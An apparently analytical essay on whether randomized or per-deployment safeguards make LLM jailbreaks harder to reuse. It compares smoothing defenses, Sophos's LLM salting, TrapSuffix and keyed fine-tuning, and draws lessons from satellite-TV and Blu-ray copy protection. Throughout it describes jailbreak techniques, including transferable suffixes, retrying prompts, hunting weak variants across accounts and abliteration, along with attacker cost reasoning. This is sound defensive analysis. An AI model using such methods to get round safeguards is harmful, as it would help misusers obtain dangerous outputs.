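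The 2025 paper suggests that scrambled prompts may look unlike anything the model saw in its refusal training, so the model is less likely to recognize a harmful request. The majority vote would then amplify the effect, since it raises the success rate of an attack that already works on most copies. Alotaibi and Ahmed's perturbation aggregator, a similar safeguard, also did little against fluent prompts.

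In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) try to repair the method by cleaning each scrambled copy before the model reads it, for instance by correcting its spelling, paraphrasing it or summarizing it. They report that their version is better than earlier defenses at refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and that it resists adaptive attacks.

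The guarantee in their title is a theorem about the vote. To be sure that the safeguard refuses with probability at least 1 − ε, it requires

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N),

where N is the number of copies. For a 95% guarantee (ε = 0.05) with ten copies, α has to be at least 0.89. With 100 copies, 0.62 is enough, but no number of copies brings the requirement below one half. Since the attacker chooses the prompt, the attacker also has a good deal of influence over α, and the theorem promises nothing about a prompt that survives scrambling and cleaning most of the time. It also covers one submission at a time, so a safeguard that only just meets the 95% guarantee still gives way to 50 retries with probability 92%.

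### Changing the settings or the model

Other designs leave the user's prompt unchanged and randomize how the model answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and its settings determine how it chooses among them. A higher "temperature" makes unlikely words more common, and other settings exclude all but the most likely words. Chen, Guo and Yan (2024) found in *FlexLLM* that a model may refuse a jailbreak under some settings and answer it under others. Their safeguard tests many settings on harmful prompts beforehand, then draws one at random for each query. It also draws the model's standing instructions from a pool of reworded versions. Customers who use somebody else's model through a programming interface can do this without paying for extra copies of the model.

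Across four attacks, FlexLLM reduced the average success rate from 33% to 15% on Dolphin, a model without refusal training, and from 9% to 3% on Vicuna. The other three models already resisted nearly all the attacks, leaving little to improve. The paper's headline claim of a reduction "from 74% to as low as 0%" appears to compare FlexLLM with a rival defense that had made one attack more successful. That attack succeeded only 10% of the time on the undefended model.

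Chen and colleagues also compared random settings with a single fixed setting. On Dolphin, the four attacks succeeded 49% of the time on average with random settings, 51% with a fixed setting, and 15% against the complete system. Random settings were clearly better only on Falcon. Most of FlexLLM's benefit therefore seems to come from choosing good settings and instructions in advance. Similarly, most of the protection in Lucas and colleagues' experiments came from voting and cleaning.

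FlexLLM's adaptive test provides little evidence about whether the defense works, because the two attacks Chen and colleagues ran scored 0% on Llama 2 both with and without it. In a separate test, attackers could pick the most favorable settings on Dolphin, and FlexLLM's results didn't change. However, the paper lists FlexLLM's score against one of those attacks as 0% in one table and 32% in another. The published algorithm also gives less weight to settings that made the model refuse, which is the opposite of what a defender wants, so either the algorithm or its description is probably wrong.

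In a related approach, *Jailbreaker in Jail*, Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023) combined outputs from several chatbots and filtered out unsafe or evasive answers. They report that attack success fell from 37.5% to 0% and refusals from 50% to 0%. They tested jailbreak prompts that were state of the art at the time, which is an easier test than an attack designed against this defense.

Choosing a model at random would be risky without the filter. If a jailbreak works on only one of eight models, each attempt has a one-in-eight chance of reaching that model, and at least one of 20 attempts succeeds with probability 93%. A developer who used only the strongest model would have blocked them all. The filter therefore has to block the attempts that reach the weak model, and it is the same on every query.

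Random selection also requires a pool of models with different weaknesses. In *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, Yang and Chen (2018) examined spam filters made of 100 decision trees, which classify messages by checking features such as the number of dollar signs. Although the trees were trained on different random samples, nine of the 57 features appeared in at least 80 of them. A spammer who changes those nine would fool most of the trees, whichever ones the filter draws. Yang and Chen therefore penalized the overused features during training before drawing a random subset of trees for each message. They report that this made the filter harder to evade.

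### When attempts are few, costly or punished

Lucas and colleagues limit their retry argument to attackers for whom queries are cheap and safe and success is worth a lot. They acknowledge that randomness hinders attackers who have no copy of the system and must improve their input by trial and error, because these attackers have to judge from noisy results whether each change helped.

For example, suppose an attacker's prompt gets past a randomized safeguard 5% of the time and a new wording would get past it 10% of the time. By a standard calculation, the attacker needs about 430 tries of each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If each try carries a one-in-1,000 risk of exclusion, as in the earlier examples, the attacker has only a 42% chance of keeping the account through this one comparison, and a search may need hundreds. On a private copy of the model, the same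 tries would be safe and nearly free.

Randomness can also hinder an attacker who needs many answers. If each attempt against a randomized safeguard has a 5% chance of success, 20 answers take about 400 attempts, and the attacker has a 67% chance of avoiding exclusion throughout. Against a fixed safeguard, an attacker who tries new wordings, each with a 5% chance of working, needs about 20 attempts to find one that works. If that wording then works for every question, the other 19 answers take 19 more attempts, and the attacker has a 96% chance of avoiding exclusion over all 39. So a fixed safeguard is better against someone who keeps resending a single prompt, but a randomized one can be better against someone with a universal jailbreak and many questions, provided the developer watches for repeated attempts and acts on them.

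Developers can get some of the benefits of both fixed and fresh randomness by calculating the random draw from the prompt's text and a secret key. The same prompt then always gets the same draw, so resending it is useless, and the attacker still can't predict the draw or reproduce it on their own machine. An attacker can get a new draw by adding a comma, but a run of nearly identical prompts is easier to spot than a search with varied prompts.

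## A different fixed safeguard for each deployment

A developer can also make one random draw for each deployment (each customer, company or product that uses the model) and keep it fixed. Resending a blocked prompt to the same deployment then doesn't help, and a jailbreak built against one deployment may fail against another. Websites protect stored passwords in a similar way, by salting them.

A website normally stores a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is quick to compute and very hard to reverse. If many sites hash passwords the same way, an attacker can hash a million common passwords once and look up every stolen hash in the resulting table. To prevent this, a site adds a different random value, called a salt, to each user's password before hashing it. The attacker then has to hash the million passwords again for each user, so attacking 10,000 users takes ten billion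 computations instead of one million.

In the cost model, salting makes K the number of users and *a* as large as C. The salt doesn't have to be secret, and sites usually store it beside the hash. But salting barely helps someone whose password is "123456", because an attacker who tries common passwords first will find it within a few guesses, whatever the salt. A jailbreak that works on nearly every model would defeat a salted safeguard just as easily.

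### What a developer could vary

A developer could give each deployment its own refusal training, guard model, standing instructions or written policy. Standing instructions are the easiest to vary, but they are hard to keep secret because users have often persuaded models to repeat them. Some guard models take a written policy as input with each request, so a developer can vary the policy's wording. Changing the wording mostly affects decisions on borderline requests, which many honest users also make.

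Varying a guard model's threshold across deployments protects less against transferable exploits than it seems to. Suppose the model scores each request from 0 to 1, and one deployment blocks everything above 0.4 while another blocks everything above 0.6. A jailbreak that scores 0.5 works only on the second deployment, but one that scores 0.3 works on both. Any jailbreak that gets past the strictest threshold gets past all the others, so an attacker only needs to build one against the strictest deployment. Using 0.4 everywhere would stop more attacks, but honest users would have to put up with more refusals.

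Two separately trained guard models can each block some jailbreaks that the other misses. How often this happens depends on how different their training was.

### Sophos's experiment

In October 2025 the security company Sophos presented LLM salting, a way to vary refusal training. Vörös (2025), in *Locking it down*, compares reusing one jailbreak against many companies' chatbots to looking up stolen hashes in a precomputed table.

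Salting fine-tunes a model to represent refusal differently inside while still refusing harmful requests. Vörös first located the refusal direction in the original model, using the difference of averages described earlier. He then trained the model on 90% ordinary helpful conversations and 10% harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. The training minimized the usual measure of how far the model's answers were from the example answers, which included refusals, plus a penalty. The penalty grew when the model's activations on a harmful request pointed along the original refusal direction. Vörös applied it only in layers 16 to 20, where refusals were most closely aligned with that direction.

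The test used 300 harmful prompts with gibberish suffixes for each of two open models, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. All 300 worked on the original model. After salting, 2.75% worked on LLaMA-2 and 1.35% on Vicuna. Roughly 40–60% still worked on LLaMA-2 after fine-tuning on the same data without the penalty, or after a change to its system prompt. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the salted models scored about the same as the originals, at roughly 47% for LLaMA-2 and 49% for Vicuna.

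The training and test prompts both came from AdvBench, so the salted models may have been trained to refuse some of the prompts they were later tested on. This overlap can't explain the whole result, because ordinary fine-tuning used the same examples and did far worse. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the penalty.

If an attacker needs only one working suffix, trying all 300 on the salted LLaMA-2 would still turn up about eight.

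### One salt or many

Sophos' announcement of the research, *Getting salty with LLMs* (2025), claims that attackers will have to recompute their attacks for each salted copy. The experiment doesn't test this, because it only tried old suffixes on salted models. An attacker who could search against a salted copy directly might find new suffixes as easily as before. More importantly, Vörös doesn't report building suffixes against one salted model and trying them on another.

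Two salted models may not differ much because of how they are trained. The training penalty pushes the model away from the original refusal direction but doesn't specify a new one, and nothing in it is random or secret. Vörös suspects that salting in effect reverses the direction, so that a suffix designed to push activations away from refusal now pushes them toward it. If so, every salted copy of LLaMA-2 would end up with roughly the same reversed direction, and a suffix built against one might work on all of them.

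A developer could fix this by choosing a secret random direction for each deployment and training the model to refuse along it. LLaMA-2-7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so two random directions are usually almost at right angles. Their cosine similarity is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, where 0 means right angles and 1 means the same direction. However, training might not be able to move refusal to any chosen direction, and a jailbreak might work through one of the other refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found.

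A proper test would build attacks on salted copy A and try them on salted copy B. Xu and colleagues define two measures that would suit it. The transfer ratio is an attack's success rate on the new model divided by its success rate on the model it was built for. In Sophos's experiment it was 0.0275 from the original LLaMA-2 to the salted one, and the figure that matters for diversification is the one from A to B. The other measure shows how concentrated an attack's success is across N models. If α₁ to α_N are its success rates on them, the index is

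(α₁/S)² + (α₂/S)² + … + (α_N/S)², where S = α₁ + … + α_N.

An attack that works on only one of ten variants scores 1, and an attack that works equally well on all ten scores 0.1. A developer who diversifies wants attacks to score close to 1. But the index ignores how often an attack succeeds, so an attack with a 90% success rate on every variant scores the same as one with a 1% success rate on each.

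Vörös leaves larger models and two other automated attacks, AutoDAN and TAP, to future work. Both attacks write fluent prompts, which are the kind most likely to use abilities that every variant needs. He tested two models from 2023 without guard models, though he recommends combining salting with them.

Ordinary gibberish suffixes may also be an easy test of salting. In *One Leak Away*, ordinary suffixes built on the public LLaMA-2-7B worked on its private fine-tuned versions 24% of the time, while a new attack that chose prompts likely to survive fine-tuning worked 70% of the time. Salting might hold up less well against an attack designed to transfer.

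### Replications and related schemes

No independent group appears to have published a replication of LLM salting. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated) cites the talk, but Xu and colleagues don't include salting among the 20 defenses they compare.

The closest thing to a replication is *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026). It uses low-rank adaptation, which takes little compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training makes some suffixes look promising in an attacker's search but produce harmless answers, so the search tends to get stuck on them. Du and colleagues altered one copy each of Qwen 2.5, LLaMA 3 and Vicuna. Suffixes built on the three original models all failed on the altered copies, which agrees with Sophos's main result.

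Du and colleagues also attacked the altered copies directly, which Vörös didn't do. Five automated attacks, including AutoDAN, succeeded 53% of the time on average against the original models and about 1% against the altered ones. (The paper's abstract gives "below 0.01%", which seems to be a fraction written as a percentage.) In a smaller test on 25 harmful requests, an attacker who knew and avoided every planted suffix failed each time, as did one who searched for up to 4,000 steps. These tests used only one of the five attacks, on one model.

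They made only one altered copy of each model, so they didn't measure transfer between variants either. But a developer could plant different suffixes for each customer, which would also help identify whoever leaked a jailbreak. The added weights for each variant take about 16 megabytes, so a thousand variants would need only about 16 gigabytes of storage on top of one shared model.

*One Leak Away* proposes a defense with an explicit secret key. Before fine-tuning the public model, a company uses the key to determine how to reorder the units within each layer and rescale some of the weights. An opposite change elsewhere cancels each one, so every answer stays the same. The company then fine-tunes the rearranged model as usual.

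| Public model | Attacks that transfer after ordinary fine-tuning | Attacks that transfer with a secret key |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 69.6% | 18.2% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 75.8% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 89.0% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 67.2% | 23.4% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with Sophos's because they include every prompt the attacker produced, even any that failed on the public model, while all of Sophos's prompts worked on the original model.

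A rearranged model gives the same answers as the public one, so every jailbreak transfers perfectly until the company fine-tunes it. The key's protection must come from fine-tuning that goes differently when it starts from rearranged weights. Reordering units shouldn't affect fine-tuning, because training treats them alike in any order, so the rescaling probably provides most of the protection. If this is right, the key affects the model's behavior only indirectly, and a company can't be sure how different two keys will make two models.

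The researchers also tested an attacker who guesses a random key, applies it to the public model, fine-tunes the result and builds attacks on that. The best of ten guesses reached an average transfer rate of 29.9% across three models, meaning roughly three prompts in ten would work. Each guess took about 12 hours on a graphics processor, so a hobbyist could carry out the whole attempt. The attacker in these experiments could not query the company's model, whereas someone misusing a public chatbot can send as many queries as the developer allows.

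*AlienLM* (2026) also gives each customer a key, but to keep their prompts private from the company that runs the model. Each customer writes in a secretly scrambled language that the model learns to read. Five copies of the model, each adapted to a different key, scored about 51 on the benchmarks with very little variation, compared with about 65 for the model without scrambling. One copy trained to read all five languages scored only about 41. Replacing a key means repeating the training, which takes hours. Safeguards may not behave the same way, but the experiment suggests that developers who want many keyed variants may have to train each one separately.

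*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) makes a model answer normally only when a request includes the right key. Otherwise, the model returns a short message saying that it is blocked. *Locket* (2025) points out that people can steal and share such keys. A key that selects a safeguard can stay on the developer's servers, so customers can't share it. *Locket* also reports that a prompt that unlocks one forbidden feature still works when the developer locks others too, so giving customers different combinations of locks wouldn't stop jailbreaks from spreading.

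### The weakest variant

Suppose that every safeguard a developer builds has a 2% chance of a serious weakness that testing misses. If all customers share one safeguard, there is a 2% chance that a weakness exists. If there are 100 variants, and their weaknesses are independent, the chance that at least one variant is weak is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

| | One shared safeguard | 100 independent variants |
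|---|---|---|
| Average share of deployments that are weak | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that at least one is weak | 2% | 87% |
| Chance that at least half are weak | 2% | Practically zero |

Diversification keeps the average number of weak deployments the same, but it replaces a small chance that every deployment is weak with a near certainty that a few are. This is a better defense against an attacker who has to reach most deployments, such as someone trying to make thousands of companies' chatbots leak customer data. Even an exploit that always works on the weak variants would reach only about 2% of the companies.

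The trade is bad when an attacker needs only one weak deployment and can search for it. If the developer picks a variant whenever someone opens an account, an attacker has a 33% chance of having a weak one with accounts on 20 different variants and a 64% chance with accounts on 50. Opening accounts then works like resending a prompt to a randomized safeguard. The attacker still has to test each account, and some will be closed along the way, but that matters little to someone with 50 accounts. The developer can make the search more difficult by tying the variant to something harder to replace than an account, such as a payment card or a verified company.

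Someone who wants help with a weapon needs many answers, but a universal jailbreak for one weak variant can supply them all through a single account. Varying the safeguard by deployment can therefore make things worse in the case that worries developers most, unless each variant is much less likely to be weak than a shared safeguard would be. With 100 variants, the developer would have to cut each one's chance of being weak from one in 50 to about one in 5,000 to bring the chance that any is weak back down to 2%. That would take far more testing.

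Real variants will probably share weaknesses, as fine-tuned versions of one model do. If their weaknesses overlapped completely, the variants would all be weak or all be sound, and the figures would be the same as for one shared safeguard. Overlap protects the developer against attackers who look for the weakest variant, but removes the protection against attackers who want to reach everyone.

Variants can also differ in strength. If suffixes transfer between them as they did between the models Ball and colleagues tested, an attacker who has broken a strong variant may be able to reach many weaker ones without extra work. An attacker who wants to break any one variant quickly would still start with the weakest.

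*Living Off the LLM* (2025) describes how unplanned variety among computers can hinder an attacker. Malware could use a language model already installed on the victim's computer to write its code, which would make the malware harder to recognize. But computers have different models, and a jailbreak that works on one often fails on another. The malware's author has to include a collection of jailbreaks, accept a lower success rate with a general one, carry ready-made code for when jailbreaking fails, or attack only computers with a model known to be vulnerable. Computers with an "uncensored" model, one trained not to refuse, are the most vulnerable because the malware needs no jailbreak.

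### Hosted models and open weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers controls every variant. It can keep the keys secret, watch for people testing many accounts, and replace a weak variant without asking customers to do anything. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, loses this control at release. A user who wants harmful answers can remove the refusal direction from the weights (abliteration) or train the refusals away. Salting that user's copy would be pointless because they can alter it further.

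When a company builds its own service on an open model, attackers can freely study the public original but can't download the company's version. Sophos and *One Leak Away* both address this situation. A fixed secret variant seems most useful here because many of these attackers want to reach a large number of companies, and trying a jailbreak prepared on the public model takes almost no effort.

*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) proposes a way to make open-weight models more resistant to abliteration, which removes their refusals. Before release, the developer edits the model so that its internal refusal signal appears as a random pattern, and adjusts later layers to recognize that pattern. This makes the usual method of finding the refusal direction less effective. Abliteration lowered Llama 3 8B's refusal score from 10.0 to 5.7 without the protection and to 7.8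 with it, where higher scores mean more refusal. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 7.1 to −16.0 without the protection and to −1.3 with it. The protected Gemma also scored lower on school mathematics problems, at 34% instead of 56%.

Truong notes that the defense is useless if an attacker has the original weights, so it can't protect a model that is already public. Everyone who downloads the protected model would also get the same random pattern, and one person who worked out how to remove it could share the result, as with any uncensored model. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for hosted models, cites a study that found 212 malicious services for sale on underground markets. Their sellers either used jailbreak prompts on public hosted models or ran uncensored models directly. Salting the hosted models could disrupt the sellers who rely on jailbreaks for a while, but they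 could switch to uncensored models wherever those were good enough.

### What developers say they do

Anthropic gives different customers different safeguards, but according to how much it trusts them. In September 2026, it described Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model in two configurations (Anthropic, 2026). Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organizations can use it directly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released earlier that year, were divided the same way, with Mythos available to a small number of trusted partners.

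Two levels of protection don't make it harder to reuse a jailbreak, because everyone at the general level faces the same safeguards. Mythos has weaker safeguards by design, and Anthropic relies on vetting to keep attackers from reaching it. An attacker who took over a vetted customer's account might not need a jailbreak.

In other respects, Anthropic standardizes its safeguards. It deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse that it had used for Claude Opus 5. The newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes a production system that uses a small classifier to read the model's activations, screen all traffic, and send about 5.5% of it on for a closer check. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38% for its predecessor. Testers spent 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal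 jailbreak, which would have been 17 hours per variant if they had divided the same effort among 100 variants.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, recounts that Anthropic planned to limit Fable 5's help with developing leading AI models by changing some users' prompts or steering the model's activations in ways customers couldn't see. Anthropic withdrew the plan within 48 hours after strong objections. A per-deployment safeguard could avoid the worst of that reaction by refusing openly, but customers might still object to learning that a competitor's copy answers questions that theirs refuses.

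No developer appears to have announced that it gives otherwise similar customers different safeguards, or that it changes safeguards on a schedule to make old jailbreaks expire. Anthropic changes its safeguards after it learns of a bypass, as it did for Fable 5, but it replaces the classifier for everyone at once. A developer could be varying its safeguards without saying so, although a scheme that followed Kerckhoffs's principle wouldn't need that secrecy.

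## Renewable and individualized copy protection

Broadcasters and film studios expect attackers to break their protections, and some have built renewable systems, which let them replace a broken protection without replacing users' devices. Copy protection needs renewability more than most fields do because it is probably the hardest setting for a defender.

Encryption normally protects a message from outsiders, but in copy protection the suspected attacker is the viewer, whose player must contain the keys to show the film. Dwork, Lotspiech and Naor point out in *Digital Signets* that the problem has no cryptographically secure solution without tamper-proof hardware, since anyone who can watch a film can also capture it and pass it on.

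The DVD's copy protection, the Content Scramble System (CSS), was not renewable, so nobody could repair it without making every DVD player obsolete. *Self-Protecting Digital Content* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2003) describes how CSS relied on secret algorithms that proved trivial to break. In principle, studios could have made new discs that refused a leaked key. But Princeton CITP's *Next-Gen DVD Encryption* explains that so many players shared each key that refusing one would have stopped a large number of customers' machines from playing those discs.

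### Satellite television

DirecTV, an American satellite broadcaster launched in 1994, sends the same signal to every home. A smart card in each receiver, with its own processor and memory, controls which channels the subscriber can watch. Each card has a unique number, but all cards of one generation share a design, so a method of reprogramming one works on the others. The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001) recounts how pirates exploited the H series, which DirecTV shipped from late 1996 to early 1999. A hacked H card opened every channel and once sold for several hundred dollars. Canadian dealers sold the programming equipment, which was legal there because DirecTV had no Canadian license.

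A DirecTV spokesman told the Los Angeles Business Journal that the company had no way to tell whether someone was using a hacked card. However, it could reprogram the cards by satellite, and the contest went through several rounds:

1. DirecTV broadcast a program that searched each card for hacked code and damaged the software on any card that had it.
2. Hackers made their cards read-only, so the program could no longer get onto them.
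3. DirecTV sent a few bytes of new data to every H card and reprogrammed the receivers to reject cards without it. Pirates had to add the bytes by hand or make their cards writable again.
4. By November 2000 the company had done this 63 times. The hackers had worked out that the bytes were pieces of a program that could disable their cards on command.
5. On Sunday, January 21, 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, DirecTV gave the command. It put an endless loop into a part of the card's memory that can be written only once, so the damage was permanent.

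Estimates of the damage vary widely. The Register reported thousands of cards and the Los Angeles Business Journal hundreds of thousands. Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack* repeats an unsourced figure of 100,000 cards, or 98% of the pirates' access, while a website cited in Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game* put the share at 75 to 80%.

The strike didn't affect pirates who used a computer to imitate a card, and hacked versions of the next card, the HU, were already on sale. According to Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates*, dozens of websites were soon offering workarounds. A DirecTV spokesman called such countermeasures "a short-term solution".

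The company's longer-term solution was to replace the cards, and in April 2002 it began mailing its fourth generation to more than ten million customers. Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again* reports that it planned to send over 15 million cards in six months at a cost of "several tens of millions of dollars", or a few dollars a card. It would then switch off the old signal, cutting off everyone without a new card, including the pirates. Widescreen Review's *DIRECTV To Begin Distribution Of New Generation Access Cards* (2002) describes this as the third change in nearly eight years and part of a longstanding plan, so a generation lasted a little under three years on average.

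In the cost model, each of the 63 updates made pirates repeat a small amount of work, the adaptation cost *a*, while a new generation of cards made them incur roughly C again. Neither ended piracy immediately. DirecTV's *Form 10-K* for 2004 reports that the company was still issuing more advanced cards and pursuing signal thieves in court, and one of them received seven years in prison. *From the Eye of a Legal Storm, Murdoch's Satellite-TV Hacker Tells All* (Zetter, 2008) describes satellite piracy as greatly diminished from its peak seven to ten years earlier. It is hard to say how much of the decline was due to the cards and how much to the prosecutions.

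### A separate key for each player

HD-DVD and Blu-ray, the high-definition successors to the DVD, used the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). Each player has a secret set of device keys, which it uses to unlock the title key that decrypts the film on a disc. If a player's keys leak, the licensing authority can blacklist them, and that player will be unable to decrypt discs made afterward. AACS has about two billion device identities, so in principle the authority can cut off one player without affecting the others.

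Blacklisting has no effect on discs that already exist. Someone who extracts a player's keys can publish the title keys of particular films, which lets anyone with those discs decrypt them. They can also publish the device keys, which can be used to decrypt every film released before the authority blacklists them.

Title keys began to appear online around December 2006, and the first player key followed in February 2007. The leaked keys belonged to software disc players, where the scheme's two billion identities were little help. The authority revoked the keys of two popular players, and all their users had to install an update to play new discs.

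The first discs that the leaked keys could not decrypt were due in shops on May 22, about three months after the player key leaked. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) attributes much of the delay to the licensing agreement, which gave manufacturers 90 days' notice before the licensing authority blacklisted their keys. Early buyers confirmed that the old keys did not work on the new discs. But five days before the official release, an Antiguan company called SlySoft updated its copying software to handle them. It had apparently extracted a key from another player and kept it secret until the authority had blacklisted the leaked ones.

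The first break lasted three months, and the repair failed before the discs carrying it officially went on sale. Even with a shorter notice period, each repair would have taken at least several weeks because discs had to be mastered and shipped. At 90 days per repair, an attacker with the keys of four players could release them one at a time and keep new discs decryptable for about a year.

The authority also has to know whose keys to revoke. Hal Finney, quoted in Metzger's *AACS and Processing Key* (2007), noted that attackers can publish an intermediate key that reveals little about which player they cracked. In the first leak, they had made little effort to hide which one it was. AACS also has features for identifying the source of a leak, but the authority may have reasons not to act on what it learns.

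### When to revoke a key

Ed Felten and Alex Halderman, computer scientists at Princeton, worked through those reasons in a series of blog posts. Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007), the post on the game theory of blacklisting, describes an attacker who has extracted a player's device keys and kept them private. Every week he posts the title keys of a few films. The authority finds out which player he compromised. If it blacklists the device keys, they won't work on future discs, so he has no reason to keep them secret. He publishes them, and anyone can then decrypt every older film. If the authority does nothing, he continues to release a few films at a time.

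Suppose that revoking a cracked player would lead the attacker to publish its device keys, ending protection on older films that is still worth $5 million. Suppose also that revocation would protect new films for three months, until the attacker cracks another player, and that each new film whose key he posts loses $1 million in sales. If he posts one key a month, he costs the studios $3 million over those three months, so the authority should leave him alone. If he posts two a month, he costs them $6 million, and the authority should revoke the player. An attacker who understands this will post one a month. One of the blog's readers objected that films earn most of their money in the first few weeks, so the old ones may be worth too little to protect. The authority also has no reason to hold back once the device keys are public, as they were in February 2007.

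Another post, Princeton CITP's *AACS*, models the contest over many rounds. It assumes that studios release discs at a steady rate and that the value of protecting each one declines exponentially, with a commercial lifetime of L days. The attacker cracks a new player every T days on average, at random. Using a cracked player wipes out the remaining value of protection on all existing discs, but the authority then blacklists it, so each one is good for a single strike. When both sides play as well as they can, the studios keep roughly this share of the protection's value:

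T / (T + L).

If attackers need three weeks to crack a player and a film's commercial life is 13 weeks, the studios keep 3/16, or about 19%. If the film's commercial life is also three weeks, they keep half. Felten guessed that in the long run cracking a player would take weeks and a film's commercial life would last months, which was bad for AACS. A reader thought commercial life was more like two or three weeks, because none of the ten best-selling DVDs had been on the chart for more than five weeks.

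In this model, the attacker does best to wait after each blacklisting before using a newly cracked player. A strike the next day would affect only the few discs released since the blacklisting. The value at risk grows as new discs come out, but more slowly as the earlier ones sell. It reaches 63% of its maximum after L days and 86% after 2L days. The best time to strike depends on both T and L.

SlySoft behaved differently, attacking the new discs before they officially went on sale. In the model, the authority can blacklist a player at once, but the real authority needed at least 90 days. SlySoft could therefore use its key immediately and still expect it to open months of future releases. It was also selling software to people who wanted to copy the latest discs, which is a different aim from costing the studios as much as possible.

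The model also leaves out inconvenience. Once CSS was broken, T was effectively zero, so under the model the studios should have gained nothing from CSS. Another reader pointed out that they kept using it, presumably because copying a DVD was still enough trouble to put many people off.

### Security code on the disc

Blacklisting can turn off a leaked key but can't correct a flaw in the way a whole class of players works. In 2003, Kocher and colleagues at the security company Cryptography Research had proposed a more flexible system. They argued that a successful format will attract determined attackers for many years, that some players will certainly be broken, and that nobody can foresee how. Protection built into the player is therefore bound to fail eventually, and its owner can't fix it. They recommended that studios put the protection on the disc instead, where it can change with every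 film.

In this design, the player contains a small virtual machine, a program that runs other programs in a controlled environment. Each disc carries its own security code, which runs during playback. The code can check the player's model and software version, what is connected to it, and whether the user is playing or copying. On a computer, it can also check for malicious software. The code then determines whether to decrypt the film. It can use the player's keys but cannot read them, so a badly written disc can't leak them. If a player has a known weakness, the studio could limit the film to standard quality until the owner installs an update, for example, instead of turning the player off.

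When an attacker finds a flaw in a player, the studio writes code that corrects for it and includes that code on its next release. A mistake in one disc's code doesn't affect other titles. Kocher and colleagues compared this to an ongoing chess game between pirates and publishers, in which "each attack has an effective response". They estimated that the virtual machine would add no more than a few cents to the cost of making a player.

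They also wanted to give manufacturers a reason to care about security. Makers of DVD players lost nothing when someone broke their products' protection, and some seemed to weaken it deliberately. On many players, a secret sequence of buttons turned off region coding, which was meant to stop discs from one part of the world playing in another. If studios could decide for each film which players to trust, customers of a manufacturer with poor security might be unable to watch the newest releases in high definition.

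An outside evaluation by ISE (2005) found several flaws in the AACS specification and concluded that the programmable design had significant advantages in many cases. The design became BD+, an additional layer of protection for Blu-ray. Cryptography Research reports in *About SPDC* that studios used BD+ on more than a hundred titles before Macrovision bought the business in November 2007 for $45 million plus warrants.

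BD+ varies the protection by title and over time, but each disc's code depends on the information the player returns. Valid players have to pass the checks on every title, so a pirate's program that exactly imitates a valid player's responses will pass them too, whatever code is on the disc. This is the interface attack that Pucella and Schneider described, and the computers that imitated DirecTV's cards worked in much the same way. The studio has to find some difference between the imitation and a real player, and the pirate then has to remove it. Repairs also take as long as mastering and shipping the next disc, and they don't protect titles that are already broken. Kocher and colleagues accepted that older films would be more exposed.

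### Shared tools and leaked content

All three systems can make a shared tool stop working. A hacked smart card, a leaked player key or a copying program must get past the protection each time someone uses it on new content, and the defender can change that protection. Kocher and colleagues concede that no technology can stop people copying a film once someone has removed its protection. The unprotected file no longer depends on the player, so renewing the player's protection has no effect on it.

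DirecTV was in the best position because much of what it sold had not yet been broadcast. A pirate whose card stopped working in January 2001 couldn't watch the Super Bowl, and recordings of earlier broadcasts were no substitute. Film studios were worse off because every disc already on sale could still be copied, but they could still profit from delay. If a film sells mainly in its first weeks, a copy that appears in the third month does limited harm. This may be why Carter Laren, one of Kocher's co-authors, told The Register (2004) that his company would "rather chase professional pirates than College students". Unlike a student who needs only one file, a professional needs a tool that keeps working on new films.

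Individualizing copies has the same limit. A reader of Felten and Halderman's blog suggested changing a film's title key every 10,000 discs, so that a published key would be useless to most other owners. To cover a million discs, attackers would have to find and publish 100 keys. Another reader replied that each new key would require encrypting the film again and making a new master disc. Even if this were free, a decrypted copy from one of the 100 batches would play for everyone.

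A game publisher can calculate each buyer's license from the details of their computer, so that a license copied to another machine fails. Each machine is then a separate variant. A skilled buyer can still remove the license check, and the altered game will run anywhere. The publisher can prevent this more reliably by keeping an essential part of the game on its own servers, so that players never get a copy of it. This is easy for an online game but doesn't work for a film, which has to reach the viewer in full.

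A shared jailbreak prompt works only when someone sends it to the developer's model, where it has to get past the safeguards each time. The developer of a hosted model can renew those safeguards faster than any of the companies above, because it doesn't have to mail cards, press discs or give manufacturers 90 days' notice. Giving accounts different safeguards could also stop the prompt from working for most of the people who copy it.

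The answer that a jailbreak produces is content, as a film is. If one user gets accurate instructions for making a weapon and posts them, other people can read them without using the model. New safeguards won't remove them, and giving each account different safeguards won't help if even one account had a weak variant. Films lose value with age, which protected the studios, but a method for making a poison could still be dangerous in ten years. If a developer's safeguards broke every ten weeks and L were 520 weeks, the formula would leave the developer with 10/530, or about 2%, of the protection's value. This estimate is too pessimistic, because a jailbreak user has to ask for each answer separately, while a leaked player key opens every older film at once.

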